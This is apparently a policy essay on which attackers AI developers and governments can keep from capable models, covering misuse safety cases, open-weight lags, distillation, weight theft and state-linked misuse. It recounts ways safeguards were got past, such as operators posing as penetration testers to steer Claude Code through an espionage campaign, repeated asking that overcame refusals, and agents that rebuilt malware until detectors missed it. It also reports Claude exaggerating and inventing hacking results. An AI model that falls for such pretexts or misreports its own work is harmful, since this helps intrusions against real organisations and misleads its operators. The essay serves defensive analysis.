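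Anthropic and *Superintelligence Strategy* disagree about whether AI developers should try to keep out the most capable states. For AI that could automate most research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough that even users backed by top-tier states would gain little, probably around the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself promises only research projects on "unprecedented" security and says it can't guarantee the result alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that trying to shut out a superpower would be self-defeating, and that isolating AI projects could provoke the attacks its scheme is meant to prevent. The deterrence it proposes depends on each side being able to see into the other's projects and damage them. Anthropic leaves room for a compromise, since it would not treat states or companies under a credible shared safety regime as threats to each other's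 weights. No such regime exists yet, so Anthropic's recommendation would require developers to defend against rival states that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter instead.

Google DeepMind pairs its biological threshold, which concerns weaker attackers, with only the second of RAND's security levels. The EU code is more flexible and vaguer. A signatory must consider non-state outsiders and insiders, but decides for itself which other attackers to expect, based on what its models can do.

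### A safety case that covers only novices

A developer that says its safeguards are good enough against a particular tier needs some way to show it. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a "novice", meaning somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

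The developer first pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and measures how long they take to obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests. Account bans are costly for an attacker, so the developer estimates how long it would take to set up a new identity and adds that time. It then estimates the yearly risk with this formula:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^{\infty} p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *p(t)* the chance that someone who has spent time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* for a world without its model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the uplift, and the developer releases the model only if the uplift is below a threshold.

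Safeguards lower the risk by using up the attacker's time. If a novice would need eight weeks with an unguarded model to reach a given chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another five, he needs thirteen weeks in total. The safeguards don't have to be unbreakable, as long as most novices give up before then. This fits Righetti's estimate that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles.

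Clymer and colleagues mention societal measures such as hardened infrastructure but leave them outside their safety case. They explain that hardening would enter the formula by lowering the damage *D* or the chance of success, with AI or without it, rather than by making a model's safeguards harder to evade.

An invented example shows what would happen if a developer did count societal hardening. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. On average they succeed 1% of the time without the model and 3% with the safeguarded model, so expected deaths rise from 100 to 300 a year, an uplift of 200. If the developer's limit is 150, it can't release the model. Now suppose better vaccines halve the deaths from each success. The uplift falls to 100, and the developer can release the same model with the same safeguards. It would have met its limit because of work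 done by health agencies, and if a government later cut the vaccine budget, the unchanged model would become too dangerous again. A company that relied on hardening in this way would have to monitor it. Clymer and colleagues ask for continuous testing of the safeguards, and they accept that developers would have to revise a safety case if other parts of an attack got easier.

The argument also depends on two simplifications that favour the low tier. It holds the number of attempts fixed, which leaves out Sandbrink's worry that a helpful chatbot could encourage people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. And it assumes the model can raise the risk past the limit only by helping novices. Experts have to establish this second assumption beforehand, because a red team chosen to outdo novices can't show how the safeguards would fare against a syndicate with ten professionals.

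The speed of an attack also matters. In one simulation, a jailbreak defeats every safeguard, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices are slow to finish an attack, so a developer that reacts within one month has time to spare. Clymer and colleagues say the method is hard to justify where a few requests can do serious harm, and they leave for future work attacks that develop faster than the developer can respond. Many cyberattacks would develop that fast.

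### Rival states as partners

Deterrence treats other states as adversaries, but they can also help keep AI from weaker attackers. The Brookings essays came out of its dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has run since 2019. They suggest that separating deterrence from denial may be politically convenient, because it gives the US and Chinese governments something to agree on while they compete in other areas.

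Zheng Lefeng puts this most directly, writing that the aim is to limit what non-state attackers can get, not to constrain either country's development of AI. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which governments designed mainly for states but which also restrained terrorists. It did so through controls on materials, national duties to supervise companies and individuals, and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that governments could copy the controls on materials for AI, since models and computing power are spread across ordinary businesses. He would keep the other two and concentrate on the most catastrophic uses.

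He also does not think an agreement between two countries would be enough. He wants the United States and China to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations. The two governments had made little progress when he wrote. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 without substantive results, and later that year agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement he calls largely symbolic.

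Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is more doubtful about enforcement. Laboratories and computers don't have the large, distinctive buildings that let inspectors verify nuclear agreements, and negotiators have never devised a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He still favours sharing information and setting basic safety standards, but he thinks these will deter or detect illicit activity only if the major powers act with a common purpose. He ends with the hope that China and Taiwan will settle their dispute.

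Cooperation of this kind could make restrictions last longer, because an agreement on what to publish would bind the most permissive developers in both countries. It would not restrain the two governments' own hackers, and neither government would be likely to sign an agreement that did.

### The tiers that nobody answers for

Under this scheme, developers handle weak attackers, governments handle strong ones, and they share the middle tier. Developers have at least written down which attackers they have in mind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers who start from the companies' thresholds may also copy their omissions, which is a reason to take the gaps seriously.

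The thresholds also make the companies' commitments look firmer than they are. Even for the low tier, which developers have accepted as theirs, they give no firm guarantee. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises delay mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong protections of their own. The company argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace.

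No government has published an equivalent table showing which agency takes over when an attacker is too strong for a company's safeguards. Anthropic's plan for CB-2 includes identifying the most worrying routes to a new weapon and sending policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. This is one of the few cases where a company's rules provide for passing a problem to the people responsible for hardening. However, the plan only promises advice, which someone in government still has to act on.

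North Korea shows how an attacker can fall between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as an example of a rogue state, so under their strategy governments should deny it dangerous AI and not rely on deterring it. But they want developers to secure their weights against terrorists, and North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking, could probably get past that security. They would have to call for stronger security than they think practical, or accept that some of the actors they want to deny dangerous AI will get it.

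### When the tiers look alike

Defenders often can't tell which tier they are facing, partly because some contractors hack for governments. Qi Haotian, another of the Brookings contributors, argues that state and non-state activity overlap because models, people and cloud services move between them. An attacker's skill used to be a rough guide to their tier, but AI may make it less reliable.

Mistaken identity matters most for deterrence. A state that is thinking about an attack compares what it would gain, *G*, with the retaliation it would suffer, *L*, multiplied by the chance *q* that the victim correctly identifies it. Threats work only if

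$$q \times L > G$$

Suppose the state would gain 10 from the attack and lose 20 from retaliation. If the victim has an 80% chance of identifying it, the expected loss is 16 and the state holds back. If that chance falls to 20%, the expected loss is 4 and the state attacks. To restore the original expected loss, the victim would need to threaten retaliation four times as severe, which would be hard to believe and dangerous if carried out against the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that AI may make attacks harder to trace. Kyle Chan's proposed hotline between Washington and Beijing is partly meant for cases where a non-state group disguises its attack on one country as the work of the other.

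A developer can secure its model's weights without knowing who might try to steal them, but it has to decide in advance how strong a thief to prepare for. If it prepares for criminals and a state attacks instead, the defence fails completely. If that state later lost or leaked the model, low-tier attackers would get it too.

Misjudging who is attacking matters less for refusals and filters, since they apply to every user alike. Vetting falls in between, because a developer that loosens its filters for customers with respectable credentials gives an advantage to any attacker who can obtain such credentials, and states are good at obtaining them. The hospital's offline copies and login checks require no judgment about tiers. So the less certain defenders are about who is attacking, the more of their effort should go into refusals and hardening, and the less they can expect from deterrence.

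## How each tier can get a capable model

The four positions disagree partly about whether someone denied access to a developer's model can get a comparable one anyway, and how soon. The shorter the wait, the stronger the case for hardening first. The possible routes, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are opening an ordinary account, using a false or stolen one, downloading an open-weight model, copying a model by training another on its answers, stealing a model's weights, and training a new model. On RAND's scale, a low-tier operation has at most $10,000 to spend, and one by a rich criminal group has at most $1 million.

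### An ordinary account

Anyone with a laptop and a bank card can use a commercial model, and even long tasks cost little. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the cost of running models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. A hobbyist with RAND's smallest budget, $1,000, could afford eleven such runs.

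Newer models can do more and are still cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder test on a simulated network with much better protection. Two OpenAI models took control of the network in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 43 hours and $429. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. An extortionist with an ordinary account could easily afford these runs, but the safeguards stop him from simply buying this result.

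According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, so an ordinary account isn't enough.

Commercial models are most useful to attackers whose requests look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude followed them in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio got access through resellers instead of opening accounts in the ordinary way.

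### False accounts and stolen keys

Resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and sell access to people whom the developer has banned or whose country it doesn't serve. They also use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. One such account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. Vetting fails here because all these customers look like one to the developer.

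Attackers also steal keys for themselves. Anthropic found that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, had taken one victim's keys from that victim's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A politically motivated hacker also used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims, so low-tier attackers can use this method too.

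A ban does little to slow an organisation that expects to lose accounts. The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, went through 273 false accounts in ten days. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another. A ban should slow a lone attacker more, and Clymer and colleagues count the time needed to set up a new identity as part of the burden safeguards impose. But a reseller does that work for the attacker, so a safety case that leaves out resellers will overestimate how long a ban delays a novice.

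Even criminals who sell AI to other criminals have depended on commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an underground service called Xanthorox, which was advertised as an independent model but ran on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. The sellers evidently found this easier than building or hosting their own model, at least in late 2025.

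An attacker who uses a false account or buys access from a reseller can get around bans and vetting, but still gets the same model as an honest customer and faces the same refusals and filters. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It has concluded that only approved users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities, because a filter can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher by their questions.

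### How far open-weight models lag

Nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model, and the user can remove any filter it has. If attackers have no other way to get a new ability, restrictions therefore keep it from them for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. Several groups have measured this delay.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
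| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two leading Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking, 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for general ability. The four-month lag it found corresponds to a gap of 8 points on that score, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap has hardly changed since 2025, when Epoch AI put it at 7 points, but AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed.

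AISI's range comes from two kinds of test, a set of 70 short tasks and the simulated network attack. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On the network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks but did worse on the network attack, scoring below a Claude model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model on hacking, but on general ability it matched one from December 2025.

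A lag measured in months is misleading when the frontier jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI warned that its figures didn't predict how soon open models would repeat such a jump. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*). On 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for 20. On the simulated network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten tries.

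Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Z.ai thought it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 clearly matched Mythos Preview, which would mean the restricted ability became public in less than five months. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so those models would date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

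Lambert also argued in early October that little had visibly changed in the month since the weights came out, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "fine". After a wave of critical software flaws emerged later that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The quiet first month and the later wave of flaws are both weak evidence, because attackers take time to adopt a tool and defenders were also using AI to look for flaws.

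These lags apply to hacking and to general ability. AISI says not to infer anything about other abilities from its results, so those results don't directly estimate how long a restriction on dangerous biology would last. Epoch's general figure suggests months, but a developer can leave virology out of an open model's training, which might make its biological ability lag further behind.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

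Downloading a model costs nothing, but the strongest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. The Flash version of GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, or 160 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2025 holds 32 gigabytes and had a list price of about $2,000. A lone attacker would need at least five of these cards, costing about $10,000, which is RAND's full budget for a low-tier operation, and would also need to know how to set them up.

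An extortionist who insists on running everything at home could settle for a smaller model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. He would therefore be up to a year behind the best closed models, several months more than the headline lag.

More conveniently, he could pay a company that hosts open-weight models. Using the rates that each model's developer advertises, AISI estimated that its 100-million-token run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the Claude models. The host can see his requests and close his account. But anyone may host these models, so he can move to another host, and one in a permissive country may not monitor requests closely.

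The refusals trained into open models offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

A test by the security firm A Security suggests that on some tasks attackers lose nothing by using an open model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how the firm planted flaws in purpose-built web applications and had seven models look for them. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. However, the firm tested the models inside its own product, its figures leave out part of the cost, and none of the closed models came from Anthropic. The result also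 may not carry over to harder targets. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. That equals RAND's smallest budget for one tool, and it doesn't include the cost of finding a victim.

The tiers therefore differ more in what they can host than in what they can download. A criminal group with $1 million can run the best open model privately, several months after a comparable closed model came out. A lone attacker has to choose between an up-to-date model on a hosting company's computers and an older one on his own. Governments have done little to change this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models' hacking ability apparently don't cover open-weight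 models.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies legitimately distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies covertly distilled Claude in 2026, through false accounts and resellers. It attributes the campaigns to named companies with high confidence, and gives counts for five of them.

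| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in ten days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

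Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 per account. The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only American models, probably to collect its customers' conversations.

Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a stake in these claims. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, which carries Reuters' account, reports them as allegations. Google has independently seen something similar on a smaller scale. Its Threat Intelligence Group identified more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to copy how Gemini reasons, and says such attempts come from private companies and researchers worldwide.

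If Anthropic is right, the campaigns show that access restrictions also affect organisations that can train their own models. Alibaba has large computing resources and already had a good model, so it wouldn't have used thousands of false accounts unless Claude's answers saved it time or money. Restrictions therefore affect part of the upper tiers as well as weak attackers, but they delay a rich company and raise its costs without stopping it from eventually getting much of what it wants.

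It is less clear how much of a dangerous ability distillation transfers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly on exploiting flaws. But Anthropic found that copying a frontier model's general reasoning can help the copy develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Both could be true if reasoning transfers readily and the most specialised skills don't. In either case, the copy has none of the original's safeguards.

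The best evidence that safeguards can hinder copying is Zhipu's attempt, before releasing GLM-5.3, to directly copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up on copying it. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to another American company's leading model and to the older Opus 4.6 because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 then became the top open-weight model for hacking in Epoch's ranking. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much the copying contributed to that, but the episode fits the earlier argument that the most permissive capable developer determines how long everyone else's restrictions last.

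A lone attacker can't run a campaign like this, but he doesn't need to, because several of the seven companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, have released open-weight models that he can download or rent. A restriction that slows Zhipu down also delays the extortionist, who relies on companies like it for his model.

### Stealing the weights

Strategists and developers often assume that a determined state could steal a frontier model. RAND's experts thought the most capable states could do so despite almost any existing security, and Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping such states out is implausible. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of outsiders breaking into a leading developer and stealing the weights of its best model. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, and none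 of the cases in Anthropic's September report is a theft of weights. Llama leaked after Meta gave the model to researchers, not through a break-in.

This absence is weak evidence that theft hasn't happened. A successful intelligence service would keep quiet about it, the victim might not know, and Google could report only on the groups it tracks. But thieves may also have had little reason to try. Google's analysts point out that an attacker who once had to break in and steal trade secrets can now send questions to a public service and train on the answers. Alibaba's use of 151 million exchanges to copy Claude also suggests that the Chinese state hasn't stolen the model's weights and shared them with industry, though a spy agency could have stolen them and kept them to itself.

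Outsiders also know little about how well developers protect weights, though the published rules give some idea of what the companies aim for. At their thresholds for known biological weapons, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require less security than RAND thinks it takes to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so a rich criminal group could steal the model of a developer that did only what these rules require. Actual security may well be better, since the weights are among a company's most valuable property, but the companies have good reason not to publish the details.

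Almost any thief could afford to run stolen weights. By RAND's 2024 estimate, the computing for 100 million tokens would cost less than $500. A criminal group that had obtained a model would still need to hire engineers and rent suitable servers without attracting notice.

Mid-tier attackers' best chance is probably to bribe an insider. Low-tier attackers would have to wait for somebody else to steal the weights and publish them.

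### Training a model from scratch

Training a model is the only route that doesn't, at least in principle, depend on anyone else's model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have trained its breakthrough model of January 2025 for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. The figure covered only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it.

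Epoch AI also estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train models. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is about 5.8 × 10²⁴. If a data-centre chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 2,000 chips would need twelve weeks for that. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour per chip would cost about $8 million. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which was released five months before Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly higher, is eleven times as large but much less certain.

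Eight million dollars fits within RAND's $10 million budget for a routine state operation but is far more than a criminal group would spend. It buys a model that is some months behind, and only if the buyer has engineers who know how to train one. A rich criminal group would do better to adapt an open-weight model. A state can pay but also needs chips, which American export controls are meant to limit. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, and that Chinese models still trail American ones by only about six and a half months. Distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small. If so, a country that had to train without help from others' models would be further behind than China appears to be.

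### No detected misuse of the most restricted models

Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or its Mythos-class models. The others used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It also says it found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos. Supporters of restriction could read this as a sign that the strictest restrictions work, since the strongest models were misused least.

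The statement covers only what Anthropic detected. If five groups had misused Fable and Anthropic had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five only 3% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would miss all five 59% of the time. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and some of Anthropic's own cases suggest that it depends on attackers' mistakes. Claude's biological filter, which Anthropic designed to stop novices from making known weapons, did little to hinder two toxin research programmes with possible military uses. Anthropic closed their accounts for getting round its ban on users in certain countries.

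Attackers also had little time or opportunity to misuse these models. Fable came out in June 2026, an export-control directive interrupted access to it within days, and the cases end in August. Anthropic never offered the Mythos models to the general public. With so few possible abusers over so short a period, there would probably be little recorded misuse even if the safeguards were mediocre.

Anthropic's count may also be missing a case. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable, the restricted model. Anthropic says that Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, and the exception it mentions is presumably Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills.

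Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable is stronger evidence than the absence of other cases, because Anthropic saw a capable adversary try, fail and go elsewhere. This is only one episode, and it was reported by Anthropic, which benefits if its safeguards look effective. But it suggests that strong safeguards push attackers to older or less capable models, and much of the misuse of Opus may come from people who would have preferred Fable.

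The table combines these findings. The entries on theft are based on RAND's estimates and the developers' published rules because there are no confirmed cases.

| Route | Price, time and hardware | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | About $85 for a long hacking task; a laptop | Yes, within filters and until banned | Yes, within filters and until banned | Yes, but the developer can watch |
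| False account or stolen key | A reseller's fee, or a theft; one stolen key worked for three weeks | Yes, still within filters | Yes, and can replace accounts | Yes, by the thousand |
| Open-weight model on a host's computers | $1 to $46 for the same task; 4 to 7 months behind on hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the host can watch |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | At least $10,000 in graphics cards for a large model | Barely, or a smaller model up to a year behind | Yes | Yes |
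| Distillation | Hundreds of thousands to 151 million exchanges, plus computing power for training | No, but can download the results | Possible on a small scale; no known case | Yes; AI companies have done it |
| Theft of weights | A break-in or an insider; under $500 to run the same task | No, unless the thief works there | Possible against weaker security | Probably |
| Training from scratch | $6 million or more for the final run; thousands of chips for months | No | No | Yes, with enough chips, and some months behind |

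## Why state-linked groups used commercial AI services

Hackers, spies, police and military researchers working for several governments have used commercial AI models, even though a state can run an open-weight model privately. Some ran whole operations through accounts that an American company could inspect.

Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed the first cases in February 2024, after closing the accounts of five hacking groups that they linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate documents, look up public information, correct code and draft phishing emails. OpenAI thought the models gave them little more than they could have got from tools without AI. By the autumn of 2025, at least one state-linked group was gaining much more.

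### The Chinese campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, the company's tool for letting Claude run commands and finish long programming tasks, to break into organisations in several countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

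Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to keep. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. In another, Claude extracted and sorted a victim's data for two to six hours, with five to twenty minutes of human work. These figures show how much labour the group saved, but they are a weaker measure of how much skill it needed, since a few minutes spent choosing the right target may matter more than hours of searching.

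The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. That worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders don't know how long it went unnoticed. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and warned victims and the authorities. Closing the accounts probably didn't end all of the group's intrusions, because there were signs that it had already passed lasting access to other teams.

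Claude was also unreliable at hacking. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check all its results. Most of the other software was open-source security tools that anyone can download, and the code the group wrote itself mainly connected them to Claude. A team that could do this could presumably connect the same tools to a different model.

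### Russian spies who automated their malware

The second major case became public on 10 September 2026. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

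GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms manufacturers. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. It then used Claude for several days to work out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. It took mail from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

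GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most unusual use of AI was to maintain its malware. When security companies find a malicious program, they normally study it and update their products to detect it, and the attackers must then spend time rewriting it. GTG-20006 set up AI agents that checked whether security products were detecting its programs. If one was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it no longer was, then prepared the new version for use. The human operator stepped in mostly to improve the agents' instructions.

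Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, "at least in theory". The group automated the evasion of products that recognise known programs, but monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as a clerk's account suddenly copying an entire mail archive, doesn't depend on recognising the program. Anthropic doesn't report how many rebuilt versions succeeded against real victims.

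Anthropic cut the group off between December 2025 and August 2026, but gives no start date or duration for its activity. In July 2026 Microsoft published an account of the hotel Wi-Fi thefts, which it attributed to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. The case is better supported than most because two companies saw the same operation, Anthropic through the attackers' requests and Microsoft through the attack itself. Closing the accounts ended the group's access to Claude, but the group kept the stolen data and any access it still had to its victims' systems.

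### Google's and Microsoft's findings

Google can see misuse of its own Gemini models, and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google's findings in late 2025 resembled the cases of 2024. In November 2025 it reported that state-sponsored groups from China, Iran and North Korea were using AI for scouting, phishing and stealing data, and that attackers got around safeguards by posing as students or researchers. It disabled the accounts and other assets it connected with the misuse. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group still described the benefit to attackers as higher productivity.

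By May, Google was describing use on an industrial scale. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that Chinese and North Korean groups were interested in using AI to find software flaws and turn them into attacks, and it lists Russian groups among those increasing their use. Some Chinese groups told a model to act as a senior security auditor, and some gave it collections of past flaws so that it would recognise similar ones. In September, SecurityWeek reported that Google had found a Chinese group experimenting with AI development tools to automate both the break-in and the work that follows it.

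Google's update of 16 November describes attackers giving entire stages of live break-ins to AI agents. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese espionage groups and criminals were experimenting with open-source agent frameworks, which split an attack among several AI agents and adjust to what the agents find. One Chinese group was building its own, probably for spying. A suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. It used AI-generated photographs for its fake recruiters. Once inside a victim's systems, it hid its malware by tampering with the settings of the victim's own copy of Claude Code, so that an employee who started the tool also installed the malware.

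The targets and weaknesses are mostly familiar. Google's chief analyst John Hultquist, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, describes attackers who still go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

In October, Microsoft attributed a campaign against hundreds of organisations to Storm-0940, a Chinese-linked group, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack*. The group broke into the IT services company ConnectWise. It used ARTEX, an open-source framework that works with any AI model, so the campaign didn't depend on a particular AI company. Most of the group's attempts failed, but it quickly gained high-level access at many organisations. ConnectWise's chief executive agreed that a group aligned with the Chinese state seemed to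 be responsible, while China's embassy in Washington rejected such accusations as smears (NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise*).

### Military researchers, police and Mali's surveillance system

Governments also used Claude for work other than hacking. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army, used it to build software for planning attacks on air defences. The software, which had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions, ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts in the order to suppress them. Partway through the project, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the finished software to a separate model that they ran on an internal network. Another Chinese user, whom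 Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system intended for the Chinese navy.

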